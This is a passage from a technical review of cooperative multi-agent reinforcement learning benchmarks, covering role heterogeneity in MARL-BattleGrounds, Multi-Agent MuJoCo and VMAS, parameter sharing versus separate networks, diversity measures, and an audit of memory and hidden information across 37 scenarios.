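The added reward can't directly account for the improvement, because its gains and losses cancel. If an agent's water falls from 9 units to 3 and then rises to 8, the bonus is −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, which is 0.1 times the net change in water. The agents earned more because they received feedback sooner, which supports the credit-assignment explanation.

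The increase is weaker evidence of sharing. If the Forager gives the Miner one unit of water, the Forager loses 0.1 and the Miner gains 0.1, so the team's immediate reward is zero. The incentive rewards a gift only indirectly, for example when a fully supplied Forager gives water away and can then drink again. Better gathering may therefore explain much of the increase.

Longer training helped MAPPO very little. Its return levelled off at around 1 billion of the 5 billion steps and then rose by only 2% of the maximum. Fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third of the nine floors. Scores on Craftax-Coop so far mostly reflect early survival. Late tasks that would require longer cooperation, such as making the diamond sword, hardly affect them.

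### Roles that agents can do without

With strict roles, agents cannot choose who does what. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called ALEM, in which any agent can try any specialised task. A specialist always succeeds, while the others succeed with probability 1 − *α*. A non-specialist therefore needs an average of 1/(1 − *α*) attempts, which is 1.4 on the easy setting (*α* = 0.3), 2.5 on medium (0.6) and 10 on hard (0.9). A Warrior could still make its own pickaxe if the Miner were far away, but on the hard setting this would usually waste a lot of time.

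The setting doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because a higher *α* also leaves less time to hand over a task and requires more agents for some jobs. ALEM's scoring is a clearer improvement, because it reports reward for ordinary achievements separately from reward for 27 achievements that involve coordination, such as mining a block together.

The two scores can differ widely. Tessera and colleagues tested teams of language models without training them on the game. On the hard setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the ordinary reward but only 4.2% of the coordination reward, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the ordinary reward and 17.5% of the coordination reward. GPT-5.4 made more trades than Gemini (48.9 against 29.3), so, as in Craftax-Coop, frequent trading did not reliably indicate how well a team did overall. The best conventionally trained team earned 17.6% of the coordination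 reward after 1 billion steps.

### Five classes with a common view

MARL-BattleGrounds is a combat game between teams of up to five agents. The standard match is five against five, with one agent of each class per team. Killing an enemy earns one point, or two if the enemy dies near its own starting edge. The first team to reach 20 points with a lead wins. Dead agents soon return. After 300 steps without a winner, the game is a draw.

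| Class | Health | Basic ability | Effect on nearby allies | Special ability, once every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 80 | 13 damage at range | 15% more damage dealt | raises its own damage by 50% for 5 steps |
| Warrior | 200 | 8 damage, close combat | 15% less damage taken | charges at an enemy, damaging, stunning and slowing it |
| Hunter | 100 | 6 damage at the longest range, slows the target | – | traps an enemy for 4 steps unless somebody damages it |
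| Rogue | 100 | 12 damage, close combat | – | 36 damage, a short stun and weaker healing for the target |
| Priest | 100 | restores 8 health | – | restores up to 200 health |

The classes have different physical abilities. The Priest can't attack, but it is the only class that can heal its teammates. The Hunter's trap is useful only if its teammates refrain from attacking at the right moment.

In a 20 by 10 arena, an agent can see up to 6 units in every direction, or 6.5 for the Hunter, unless obstacles block its view. By default, however, every agent also receives its living teammates' sensor readings, which removes most of this restriction within a team.

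In an example from Hawili and colleagues, a Mage stands about 3.5 units from its Priest, well within range, but a wall blocks its view. The Warrior can see the Priest, so the Mage receives the Priest's position and health through the Warrior's readings. The same happens when any teammate spots an enemy. The Hunter sees 17% more area than the other classes, but it doesn't have to learn to report what it finds.

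The living members of a team thus have nearly the same information about the battle. They can all be unaware of an enemy behind a wall, but one rarely knows something important that another does not. An agent must still see a target itself to attack it, so blocked sight limits its actions more than its knowledge.

Because teammates pool their sensor data, MARL-BattleGrounds mainly tests whether agents with different abilities can act together. This can be hard even when all agents have the same information, as in Overcooked. The benchmark barely tests whether agents can work out what a teammate knows, and the tournament ratings can't provide evidence about that skill because the rules require pooling. Turning pooling off in otherwise identical games would show how much a team depends on it.

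### Learning to beat scripted teams

Hawili and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward versions of IPPO and MAPPO, along with recurrent QMIX and PQN-VDN. Every method used one shared network for all five classes, so the results don't show whether separate networks would help.

After 40 million steps, all six methods lost to the three scripted teams by an average of 1.7 to 12.5 points per game. After 250 million, all six ranked above the scripted teams. Recurrent IPPO, which won the 579 of 600 games mentioned in the previous section, ranked first. As in HeMAC, IPPO did at least as well as MAPPO, but each method's final rating comes from only one training run.

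IPPO learned skills that worked beyond its training games. In later matches on new maps, its average lead was 7.6 points against the scripted team it had never trained against, and 7.7 and 8.0 against the two it had faced in 5% of training games. The similar leads suggest that it wasn't relying on the particular weaknesses of those two teams.

Agents that aim, retreat and choose targets better can beat a weak opponent without doing much for one another, so Hawili and colleagues replayed all 7,200 tournament games and compared the teams' behaviour with their ratings. Higher-rated teams stood closer together, which let more agents benefit from the Mage and the Warrior. The share of basic healing that restored missing health, instead of going to healthy allies, ranged from 46% for the lowest-rated team to 81% for IPPO. The share of kills with at least two helpers rose from 71% to 84%. Attacking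 at the same time was unrelated to rating.

These patterns are suggestive, but there were only nine teams, and the three weakest were the scripted ones, so any habit that distinguishes trained teams from scripted ones will appear to be linked to strength. Training also gave small rewards for useful healing and for staying near the Priest, so some of these habits may reflect what the designers rewarded. After correction for the 138 measures tested, the only remaining trend was that the scripted teams relied more heavily on the Warrior's charge.

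### Eight endgames

Hawili and colleagues also designed eight nearly lost positions, similar to chess puzzles. In each, the team has 5 to 10 steps to beat a scripted opponent, and a winning sequence of moves is known. In one position, the Hunter traps the enemy Rogue and then holds its fire. The Priest, with 1 health point left, heals the Hunter to keep it alive as bait for the enemy Warrior. Meanwhile, the Mage kills the enemy Mage and the trapped Rogue, then finishes off the Warrior.

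None of the nine systems solved any of the positions. They won 23 of 18,432 games, and none won any position significantly more often than a team acting at random. The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because the game has no randomness and five of the systems never choose actions at random. Each of those five played 256 identical games at each position. All 23 wins came from the other four systems, which played 8,192 games.

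The opponents are deterministic too, so an open-loop policy that replayed the known solution would win every time. The rules prevent this by barring teams from training on these positions. The endgames test whether a team can find a precise plan in an unfamiliar situation. One player controlling all the agents would face much the same puzzle, so the failures don't show that cooperation specifically is the problem. In five of the positions, the team nearly always lost within two steps because the opponent killed a weak teammate, such as a Priest with 1 health point. The agents may never have learned to protect a teammate that weak.

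### A stranger in the team

Replacing one agent tests more directly how much a team depends on its members' habits. In a form of cross-play, Hawili and colleagues replaced the agent playing one class in the winning IPPO team with an agent trained by another method. With five classes and five other methods, this produced 25 mixed teams.

In 24 of them, the team did 0.8 to 7.2 points worse per game after the replacement. The original team led by about 4.4 points on average across its nine opponents, so the worst replacements made a winning team lose. In HeMAC, by contrast, LeRoy and Kolb found no drop when they replaced one of four agents.

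A weaker replacement would lower the score even if it cooperated perfectly, but individual weakness doesn't explain the whole pattern. PQN-VDN had the second-highest rating, yet its agents tied for the largest drop in score when used as replacements. They stayed very close together in their own team, but in IPPO's team they stood an average of 1.37 units farther from their teammates, often too far to give or receive help. Across all the replacements, those that stood farther away generally lowered the score more. The other four agents hardly changed their positions in response.

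In Hanabi, agents that did not train together misread each other's private codes for hidden cards. Here, teammates share almost everything they see, but habits as simple as where to stand still make agents incompatible with new partners. Agents can therefore come to depend on their training partners even without hidden information.

### An expert with five bodies, then one

The game's lead developer also played six games against or alongside the trained agents. Controlling all five members of a team, the developer beat IPPO 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. The developer saw only what the team could see, but had unlimited time to think.

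The largest difference was in timing. The developer used 89% of special abilities within four steps of a teammate's, compared with about 60% expected by chance. IPPO's 57% was no better than chance. The developer's Mage had an enemy in reach for 14 of its 15 uses of the damage boost, while IPPO's Mage had none in reach for any of its 16. Timing the boost this way depends on one agent's own decisions, so poor cooperation can't explain all of IPPO's losses. The developer also controlled all five agents and so didn't have to coordinate with other decision-makers. These games show how much a common plan could add, but they don't show that a team of five people would cooperate better than IPPO.

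The developer then played only the Mage, with IPPO controlling the other four agents, against PQN-VDN. This team won two of three games, with margins within the range of IPPO's usual results against that opponent. Yet the developer gave the partnership the lowest rating, 1 out of 7, for fluency, trust and predictability, and reported adapting to teammates that didn't adapt in return. Three games and one person's ratings are too little evidence to judge how well IPPO works with people, particularly since that person designed the game, but they show that a team can win even when its human member doesn't feel that the others are cooperating.

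## VMAS and Multi-Agent MuJoCo: when a task rewards different behaviour

In Craftax-Coop and MARL-BattleGrounds, the rules create roles by giving each agent abilities that its teammates lack. Agents with the same abilities may also earn more reward by behaving differently, for example when a team has to reach two goals and either agent could go to either goal. Researchers have studied this mainly in the simulators Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides one robot's body among several agents, and VMAS (the Vectorized Multi-Agent Simulator), which moves teams of simple robots around a flat surface.

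### What four agents lose by sharing a policy

In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) use a small game to show how much a team can lose when all its agents follow the same policy. In the version with four agents, each agent chooses 0 or 1 without observing anything. The team earns 1 point if the choices, in agent order, are 0011 or 1100, and nothing otherwise.

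Suppose all four agents choose 0 with the same probability *p*. Both winning combinations contain two 0s and two 1s, so each comes up with probability *p*²(1 − *p*)², and the team's average score is 2*p*²(1 − *p*)². This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/8. With separate policies, the first two agents can always choose 0 and the last two always 1, which scores 1 every time.

Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for any even number of agents *n*, the best shared policy scores 2/2^*n*, which is 1/2 for two agents and about 0.002 for ten. The two-agent case is the same problem as the two-door task in the first section.

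As in that task, an agent index removes the problem, because a shared network can then learn "agents 1 and 2 choose 0, agents 3 and 4 choose 1". The example therefore shows that identical agents need something to tell them apart, but not that they need separate networks. Zhong and colleagues accept that an index can help, but object that agents who share a network still interfere with each other's learning. Only experiments can settle whether they do.

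### One robot, up to 17 agents

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which a single program usually learns to move a robot with several joints. Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints among agents that share one reward for moving well. The task names give the number of agents and the number of joints each controls. For example, HalfCheetah 2x3 has two agents that control three joints each, and HalfCheetah 6x1 has six agents that control one each. The largest commonly used task is Humanoid 17x1.

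A setting determines how far along the body each agent can observe. At 0, an agent receives readings only from its own joints. At 1, it also receives readings from the joints directly connected to them, and so on. An agent that moves the cheetah's front leg may therefore get no readings from the back leg. But because all the joints belong to one body, an agent may be able to infer a good deal about the others from how its own part moves. The audit in the next section includes MABrax, a version of these tasks written in JAX.

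The agents differ physically, since the same push has different effects at a hip and at an elbow. They also cooperate very closely. Zhong and colleagues report that the two agents in HalfCheetah learned to hit the ground alternately, producing a fast gait that neither could produce alone.

### HAPPO against MAPPO

Heterogeneous-agent reinforcement learning (HARL) is a family of methods built for such teams. The best known is HAPPO, which gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each update accounts for the changes just made to earlier agents.

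Another small game shows why the order of updates can matter. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn 2 points if exactly one of them chooses 1, nothing if neither does, and lose 1 point if both do. Suppose each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7. An agent that switches to 1 can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points, while choosing 0 would earn only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If both agents update at once, both switch to 1 and they lose a point. If one switches before the other updates, 0 becomes the better choice for the other, so it chooses 0 and they earn 2 points.

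In 2021, Kuba and colleagues reported that HAPPO and a related method, HATRPO, beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on every Multi-Agent MuJoCo and StarCraft task they tested. In the 2023 comparison, HAPPO generally earned more reward than MAPPO on five Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, but Zhong and colleagues say the margins were not very large. They think one versatile policy was often good enough to control all the body parts. On the 17-agent Humanoid, however, HAPPO learned to walk while MAPPO failed completely.

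MAPPO's agents shared a network in these experiments, so MAPPO and HAPPO differed in both network sharing and the order of updates. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues trained a version of HAPPO with a shared network on the Walker robot. It did worse than normal HAPPO, and the gap was larger with six agents than with two. But this test is slightly unfair to sharing because, as Feng and colleagues point out, HAPPO's guarantee of steady improvement assumes that updating one agent leaves the others unchanged. With a shared network, every update changes all the agents, and the policy can shift much further than intended.

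A later and more informative experiment, in *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), tested several methods on the 17-agent Humanoid, including MAPPO with and without a shared network. The paper's own method updates all agents at once, yet it performed about as well as the methods with separate networks, including HAPPO. MAPPO with an ordinary shared network did clearly worse. Updating agents in sequence therefore doesn't seem necessary on this task, and ordinary network sharing looks like the main obstacle. Results on the Humanoid vary a lot between training runs, so small differences among the better methods mean little.

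Separate networks can do worse than a shared one. Zhong and colleagues measured a win rate of 16.2% for HAPPO and 29.7% for MAPPO on SMACv2's Zerg map with 10 units against 11. With five units on each side, the two methods were about equal. SMACv2's random teams are a likely reason, since each of HAPPO's networks has to learn every unit type from one agent's experience, while MAPPO's shared network learns from all ten agents.

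Zhong and colleagues' football results suggest the opposite. HAPPO's lead over MAPPO grew from 2 percentage points in a simple passing scenario to nearly 11 in a hard counterattack, where HAPPO scored in 88.1% of attempts and MAPPO in 77.4%. They attribute this to the greater variety of roles. But the scenarios with more roles are also harder and have more players, so the wider lead may have other causes. HeMAC's comparison of its three challenges has the same problem.

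### Why an index can fail in training

In principle, a shared network given each agent's index can do whatever separate networks can. Tessera and colleagues tested how well it learns to do so in two ten-step games. One rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. At each step, all agents observe everyone's previous actions. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs.

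| Agents | Different actions: separate networks | Shared | Shared with index | Same action: separate networks | Shared | Shared with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The index helped when different actions were best, though it recovered less than half of the advantage of separate networks, and it reduced performance when the same action was best. Even these small networks could represent a perfect policy for either game, because each agent only has to pick one fixed action. The low scores therefore come from training, which lasted only 10,000 steps.

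Tessera and colleagues attribute the problem to conflicting updates. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the same observation but should choose different actions. An update that makes agent 1 more likely to choose action 0 changes the weights that process the observation, which pushes agent 2 towards action 0 as well. Agent 2's next update then undoes some of agent 1's progress.

To test this explanation, they removed the observations and gave the network only the index. The updates then barely conflicted, and the team scored higher in the game that rewards different actions, whatever its size. Most real tasks require observations, so removing them can help diagnose the problem but not fix it.

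HyperMARL addresses this with a hypernetwork, a second network that takes an agent's label and produces the weights for that agent's policy network. The policy network then receives only the observation. Feeding the observations into the hypernetwork as well lowered performance on both tasks tested, which supports the paper's explanation.

HyperMARL's success doesn't necessarily show that agents can specialise while sharing most of what they learn. In its simplest version, each agent's weights are its own set plus an offset shared by all agents. Without the offset, this would be the same as training separate networks. The version that learned to control the Humanoid has hidden layers and shares more between agents. Its main drawback is its large number of parameters.

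### VMAS and its sensors

VMAS is a two-dimensional physics simulator that runs many copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. Its robots are mostly discs that propel themselves, as in MPE, but they can also carry objects or be joined together. Researchers can give a robot a range sensor, which measures how close other objects are in different directions, up to a set radius. They can therefore easily vary how much the robots know about each other.

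The tasks also differ in how much they require agents to behave differently. In Dispersion, four agents must spread out to different goals. Tessera and colleagues found that teams with a shared network and an agent index struggled there even with longer training, while teams with separate networks learned the best policy. In Navigation, shared networks kept up with separate ones in teams of two and four, even when every agent had its own goal. Tessera and colleagues think the results differ because Navigation rewards agents often and Dispersion only rarely.

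### Two robots and a wall with two gaps

Physical and behavioural heterogeneity can occur separately. For example, a large robot and a small one can follow the same policy. Bettini and colleagues built several VMAS tasks to find out when agents that share a policy can still behave differently. They compared HetGPPO, which trains a separate network for each agent, with GPPO, the same method with a shared network. Both let nearby robots exchange information, and neither used an agent index.

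In one task, a large robot and a small robot are connected by a rigid bar and have to carry it through a wall with a large gap and a small gap, which swap places at random. The robots observe their velocities and the positions of the gaps and the goal, but not their own sizes. With separate networks, the large robot learned to use the large gap and the small robot learned to use the small one. With a shared network, the team never got through.

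The shared network failed because the robots' physical difference matters to the task and nothing in the network's input showed which robot it was controlling. Including each robot's size or an index in the input would have supplied this information, so this experiment doesn't show that the robots need separate networks.

Agents with a shared policy can sometimes infer their roles from other observations. In another task, two identical robots start at opposite ends of a narrow corridor and have to swap places. One robot can move into a recess in the middle, where there are two, to let the other pass. Separate networks learned this in about 20 training iterations, while the shared network needed about 300 because it had to learn to assign roles from the robots' positions and velocities.

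Both versions worked perfectly in simulation, so Bettini and colleagues tried them on real robots. The team with separate networks did as well as before, but the shared policy completed only 5 of 10 runs within a minute. Velocity measurements are less accurate on real robots, and small errors made the shared policy keep switching which robot should give way. The networks had no memory, and a recurrent policy might have done better by retaining the role each robot had taken.

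### Measuring how differently agents behave

Reward alone doesn't reveal whether agents have learned different behaviour. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, therefore proposed a measure, abbreviated SND, that compares the agents' policies directly:

1. Record the observations that agents receive while carrying out the task.
2. Feed each observation to two agents' policies, and measure the distance between the two resulting probability distributions over actions.
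3. Average over all the observations to get the behavioural distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between agents *i* and *j*.
4. Average over all pairs of agents:

SND = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*), with the sum over all pairs.

The distance in step 2 is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. If one agent would push left with a force of about 0.5 and another would push right with the same force and the same amount of randomness, the distance is 1.

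SND is 0 if all agents would respond identically to every recorded observation. It falls when several agents have the same role. Suppose four agents form two groups of two, with a distance of 1.5 between groups and 0 within them. Four of the six pairs span both groups, so SND is 4/6 × 1.5 = 1. This fits an experiment with two goals, in which Bettini and colleagues measured 1.49 for two agents with a goal each and 0.98 for four agents in two groups.

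They also trained four agents to navigate to goals, varying the number of different goals from four to one. The reward was the same in all four cases, but SND fell as more agents shared a goal, and was close to 0 when they all did. A low SND suggests that agents could share a network and learn faster.

The measure assumes that all agents have the same observation and action spaces, so it can't directly compare HeMAC's Observers with its Quadcopters. It also doesn't show whether differences in behaviour are useful. In one of the bar-carrying tasks, teams with a shared network and teams with separate networks both got the maximum reward, although the separate policies were much more diverse. The separate policies did better only when Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations.

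A related method sets SND to a target value during training. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes each agent's policy as the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The program scales the individual part to reach the target. Choosing the target is difficult without knowing how much diversity the task rewards, and Tessera and colleagues had trouble finding good targets for teams of more than two agents.

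### Which rewards favour different behaviour

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study this question by analysing the reward function. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner aggregator combines all agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer aggregator combines the task scores into the team reward. Agents behave alike if they all divide their effort the same way, and the heterogeneity gain is the most reward the team can add when agents divide it differently from one another.

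In a task with two agents and two goals, suppose the inner aggregator is the maximum and the outer one is the minimum. Each goal's score is then the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. If one agent puts all its effort into goal A and the other into goal B, both scores are 1 and the team earns 1. If both agents must divide their effort in the same way, the best they can do is split it equally between the goals, which gives two scores of 1/2 and a team reward of 1/2. The heterogeneity gain is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

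If the inner aggregator is the average instead, the gain disappears. Two specialists give each goal an average effort of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, so the team earns 1/2. Two agents that each split their effort equally also earn 1/2.

The answer can change if each agent has to put all its effort into one goal instead of dividing it among several. The table compares both cases. "Min of max" means the minimum over goals of the maximum over agents.

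| Team reward | Best when agents may differ | Best when they act alike, divisible effort | Gain, divisible effort | Gain, indivisible effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min of max | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mean of max | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Min of mean | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Max of max | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Amir and colleagues trained agents on this game and got gains within 0.01 of these values. The gain in the indivisible case depends on their strict definition of a homogeneous team, whose agents must actually make the same choice and therefore earn 0. A shared policy that picked a goal at random would send the agents to different goals half the time and average 1/2 under min of max. Kuba and colleagues' example above allows a shared policy to be random, so its agents can score 1/8.

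### The curvature condition

The general rule depends on how the aggregators respond to unequal effort. Suppose one agent contributes more to a task and another less, while the total effort stays the same. The aggregator is Schur-convex if this raises the score, as with the maximum, and Schur-concave if it lowers the score, as with the minimum. The average depends only on the total, so it counts as both.

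Amir and colleagues prove that there is no heterogeneity gain when effort is divisible and the inner aggregator is Schur-concave. If every agent in any team of specialists switches to the team's average allocation, each task still receives the same total effort, but in equal shares. A Schur-concave score can't fall when effort becomes more equal, so the team does at least as well with all its agents acting alike.

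If the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, and a higher score on any task always raises the team's reward, the gain is positive, except that there may be no gain when a team whose agents act alike does best by putting all its effort into a single task. This happens with max of max, where the team needs only one good score. Specialists have an advantage under a Schur-concave outer aggregator such as the minimum, because the team has to attend to every task. The maximum and minimum don't meet the theorem's strictness conditions, so Amir and colleagues calculate their gains separately.

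Different behaviour helps most when one committed agent is enough for each task and the team can't neglect any task. Level-Based Foraging has this kind of reward when each food item needs only one agent. Different behaviour doesn't help in a war game where agents divide troops among battlefields and only the total on each battlefield matters, since one agent sending ten soldiers has the same effect as two agents sending five each.

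The theory assumes that agents are interchangeable, so it covers behavioural but not physical heterogeneity. It doesn't explain, for example, why the large robot should use the large gap. It also accounts only for the reward, not for how actions change the environment. Amir and colleagues leave open when those changes alone would make it worthwhile for agents to behave differently.

### Goals, tag and football

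Amir and colleagues trained teams on three VMAS tasks to test whether the rule also holds for moving agents. They compared MAPPO with separate networks to MAPPO with a shared network.

In Multi-goal-capture, two agents move towards two goals. An agent's effort on each goal depends on its relative distance from the two, so an agent at distance 1 from goal A and 3 from goal B has efforts of 0.75 and 0.25. In Tag, two agents chase two scripted opponents through obstacles, and an agent's effort on an opponent is 0 until it catches that opponent and 1 afterwards. In Football, one agent should go for the ball while the other blocks a defender. The aggregators make up only part of the Football reward, and the rest depends on the ball's progress and the defender's distance from the ball.

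The table gives the average gains and standard deviations. The three tasks use different scales, so only the comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Team reward | Multi-goal-capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min of max | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| Mean of max | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| Min of mean | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | – |
| Mean of mean | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |
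| Min of min | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.08 ± 0.73 |
| Max of max | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.30 ± 0.15 | – |

The pattern fits the theory well. Min of max has the largest gain in every task. Min of mean has a gain in Tag, where effort is indivisible, but not in Multi-goal-capture, where it is divisible. The football results are particularly useful because only the added reward changes. Separate networks had no advantage in two-player football with mean of mean, even though the game might seem to require different roles.

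The evidence for mean of max in Tag is much weaker. Amir and colleagues count its gain as positive, but the gain could easily be zero, because the standard deviation over nine training runs is four times the average.

The negative values show that the measured gains depend on more than the reward. The true heterogeneity gain can't be negative, because agents that are allowed to differ can also behave alike. But separate networks can take longer to learn the same behaviour, so they may still be behind when training stops. In a larger version of Tag, with eight chasers and three opponents, the gain was 1.24 for min of max and −3.71 for one of the rewards for which Amir and colleagues expected no gain. On a large team, the loss from slower learning can therefore be larger than the gain from different behaviour.

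### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also turned the question around and had a program look for rewards with a large heterogeneity gain. Their method, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), repeats these steps:

1. Run a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the current version of the task.
2. Calculate the difference between their total rewards.
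3. Work out how a small change in each of the task's adjustable settings would affect this difference, and change the settings in the direction that increases it.
4. Continue training both teams.

Step 3 is possible because VMAS is differentiable, meaning a program can trace the effect of a setting through the whole simulated episode. The method can also minimise the gain, which would help a designer who wants agents to be able to share a network.

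In the main test, each of the two aggregators in Multi-goal-capture had its own setting. A setting of 0 made the aggregator an average, while higher values moved it towards the maximum and lower values towards the minimum. Starting from 0, HetGPS moved the inner aggregator towards the maximum and the outer one towards the minimum, as the theory predicts. It did the same when Amir and colleagues started it at the opposite extreme, with the inner setting at −5 and the outer one at 5. After 100 million steps, the settings averaged about 23 and −17.

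This confirms the theory in a task with movement, but it is a fairly easy test of the search, because Amir and colleagues chose two settings whose best directions they already knew. HetGPS would be more valuable if it could find useful changes to a map, to the robots' sensors or to how they move, where no theory predicts the answer.

### When agents can see each other

The gain also depends on what agents observe. In the basic version of Multi-goal-capture, each agent observes the goals' positions but not its teammate's. With min of max and a shared network, both agents tended to head for the midpoint between the goals. Neither could tell which goal the other would take, so the midpoint was a safe compromise, much like the listener in MPE waiting in the middle of the landmarks.

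Amir and colleagues then gave the agents range sensors that detect nearby teammates. They report that the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensor's radius grew from 0 to 0.35, and that it disappears when observations are rich enough. Agents with a shared network could now sense each other and go to different goals, so they no longer needed different policies to behave differently.

Separate policies thus made up for information that the agents lacked. Two agents that can't see each other can still cover both goals if one has learned always to take goal A and the other always to take goal B. Agents that can see each other don't need fixed goals, because they can choose during the episode. Agents with a shared network could also learn fixed goals if each were given an index, although the experiments with HyperMARL suggest that they might be slow to do so.

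The heterogeneity gain therefore depends on what agents can observe as well as on the task's reward. Shortening the agents' sight may increase the advantage of separate networks without changing the robots or their goals, and adding a sensor or an agent index may remove it. A large gain does not necessarily mean that agents need to share information. The gain in Multi-goal-capture is largest when agents know least about each other, yet a team with separate policies can solve that version without exchanging any information.

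## An audit of 37 scenarios: do agents need memory and each other's information?

Hidden information therefore needs to be checked separately from the heterogeneity gain. In their 2026 audit, cited in earlier sections, Tessera and colleagues trained standard agents on 37 scenarios from seven sets of tasks. They then tested whether memory raised the agents' scores and whether one agent's information helped to predict another's actions. The memory results are useful, though a lack of improvement is hard to interpret. The measure of private information has a more basic problem, because its exact value is zero for any team whose agents act separately.

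### Six measures

Five of the six measures use entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number. An agent that is equally likely to go left or right has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always goes left has 0. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much learning *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. The conditional version, *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), is the reduction for somebody who already knows *Z*.

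For example, suppose the guard from the SMAC section blocks the north or the south road, each half the time, and always picks the road that the scout's light indicates. The light then provides 1 bit of information about the guard's action. If the light always matches the enemy's road, it adds no information for someone who already knows that road, so the conditional mutual information is 0.

In the formulas below, *O_i* is what agent *i* observes now, *A_i* is its action now, and *H_i* is its history up to the previous step.

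- The memory gap is the average return of recurrent policies minus that of feed-forward policies: Δ = *J*(recurrent) − *J*(feed-forward).
- Reliance on the current observation is how much that observation reveals about the agent's action: *I*(*O_i*; *A_i*).
- Use of history is how much the agent's history adds for somebody who already knows its current observation: *I*(*H_i*; *A_i* | *O_i*).
- Private information flow is how much agent *i*'s history and observation add to a prediction of agent *j*'s action, for somebody who already knows *j*'s own history and observation: *I*(*H_i*, *O_i*; *A_j* | *H_j*, *O_j*).
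- Same-step coupling is how much one agent's action reveals about another's simultaneous action, beyond what their current observations reveal: *I*(*A_i*; *A_j* | *O_i*, *O_j*).
- Influence over time is how much agent *i*'s past adds to a prediction of *j*'s action, for somebody who knows *j*'s past. It is the average over all steps of *I*(*H_i*; *A_j* | *H_j*).

Tessera and colleagues divided each of the last five measures by the uncertainty left to explain, so the values run from 0 to 1. A private information flow of 0.10 means that agent *i*'s information removes 10% of the remaining uncertainty about agent *j*'s action.

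### Training runs and shuffled actions

Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with recurrent and feed-forward policies, using ten random seeds per scenario. Every agent had its own network, so the problems of parameter sharing could not affect the results. They trained only IPPO on the original Overcooked layouts because each cook sees the whole kitchen. Training ran from 10 million steps in MPE and SMAX to 10 billion in Hanabi.

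The audit judged the memory gap by pairing runs with the same scenario, algorithm and seed, then applying a one-sided statistical test with a 5% threshold. It also required use of history to exceed a baseline. This was true in all 37 scenarios, so the verdicts on memory depended only on the return gap.

The baseline is necessary because estimates from limited data are usually above zero even when two variables are unrelated. To compute it, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures, which their released software does five times per run. They counted a property as present if its value on the original data exceeded the average on the shuffled data, taking the highest value for any agent under any training set-up.

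### Results by set of tasks

| Set of tasks | Scenarios | Memory raised the score | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, fixed line-ups | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, random teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
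| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory raised the score in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%), and private information flow appeared in 26 (70%). The counts imply that 12 scenarios had both, 4 only the memory gain, 14 only private information flow, and 7 neither. Tessera and colleagues conclude that hidden facts about the environment and hidden facts known to a teammate are separate sources of difficulty, and that success on popular benchmarks often requires less reasoning than the Dec-POMDP model suggests. MPE was the only set in which every scenario met all four criteria.

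### Three particle tasks and a noise test

Memory raised the return by 6.50 in Simple Reference, 14.84 in Speaker-Listener and 2.50 in Simple Spread. The small gain in Spread is plausible, because the only physical facts hidden from an agent there are its teammates' velocities. But policies used history most in Spread and least in Simple Reference, even though memory raised the return more in Simple Reference. The return scales differ between tasks, so this comparison is loose, but how much a policy uses its history evidently doesn't determine how much memory raises its return.

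The large gain from memory in Speaker-Listener is harder to explain, since a listener hardly needs memory if the speaker repeats its message at every step. Memory may have made the speaker's code easier to learn, or helped the listener ignore an occasional wrong message. Either way, a gain from memory doesn't prove that a good policy needs it.

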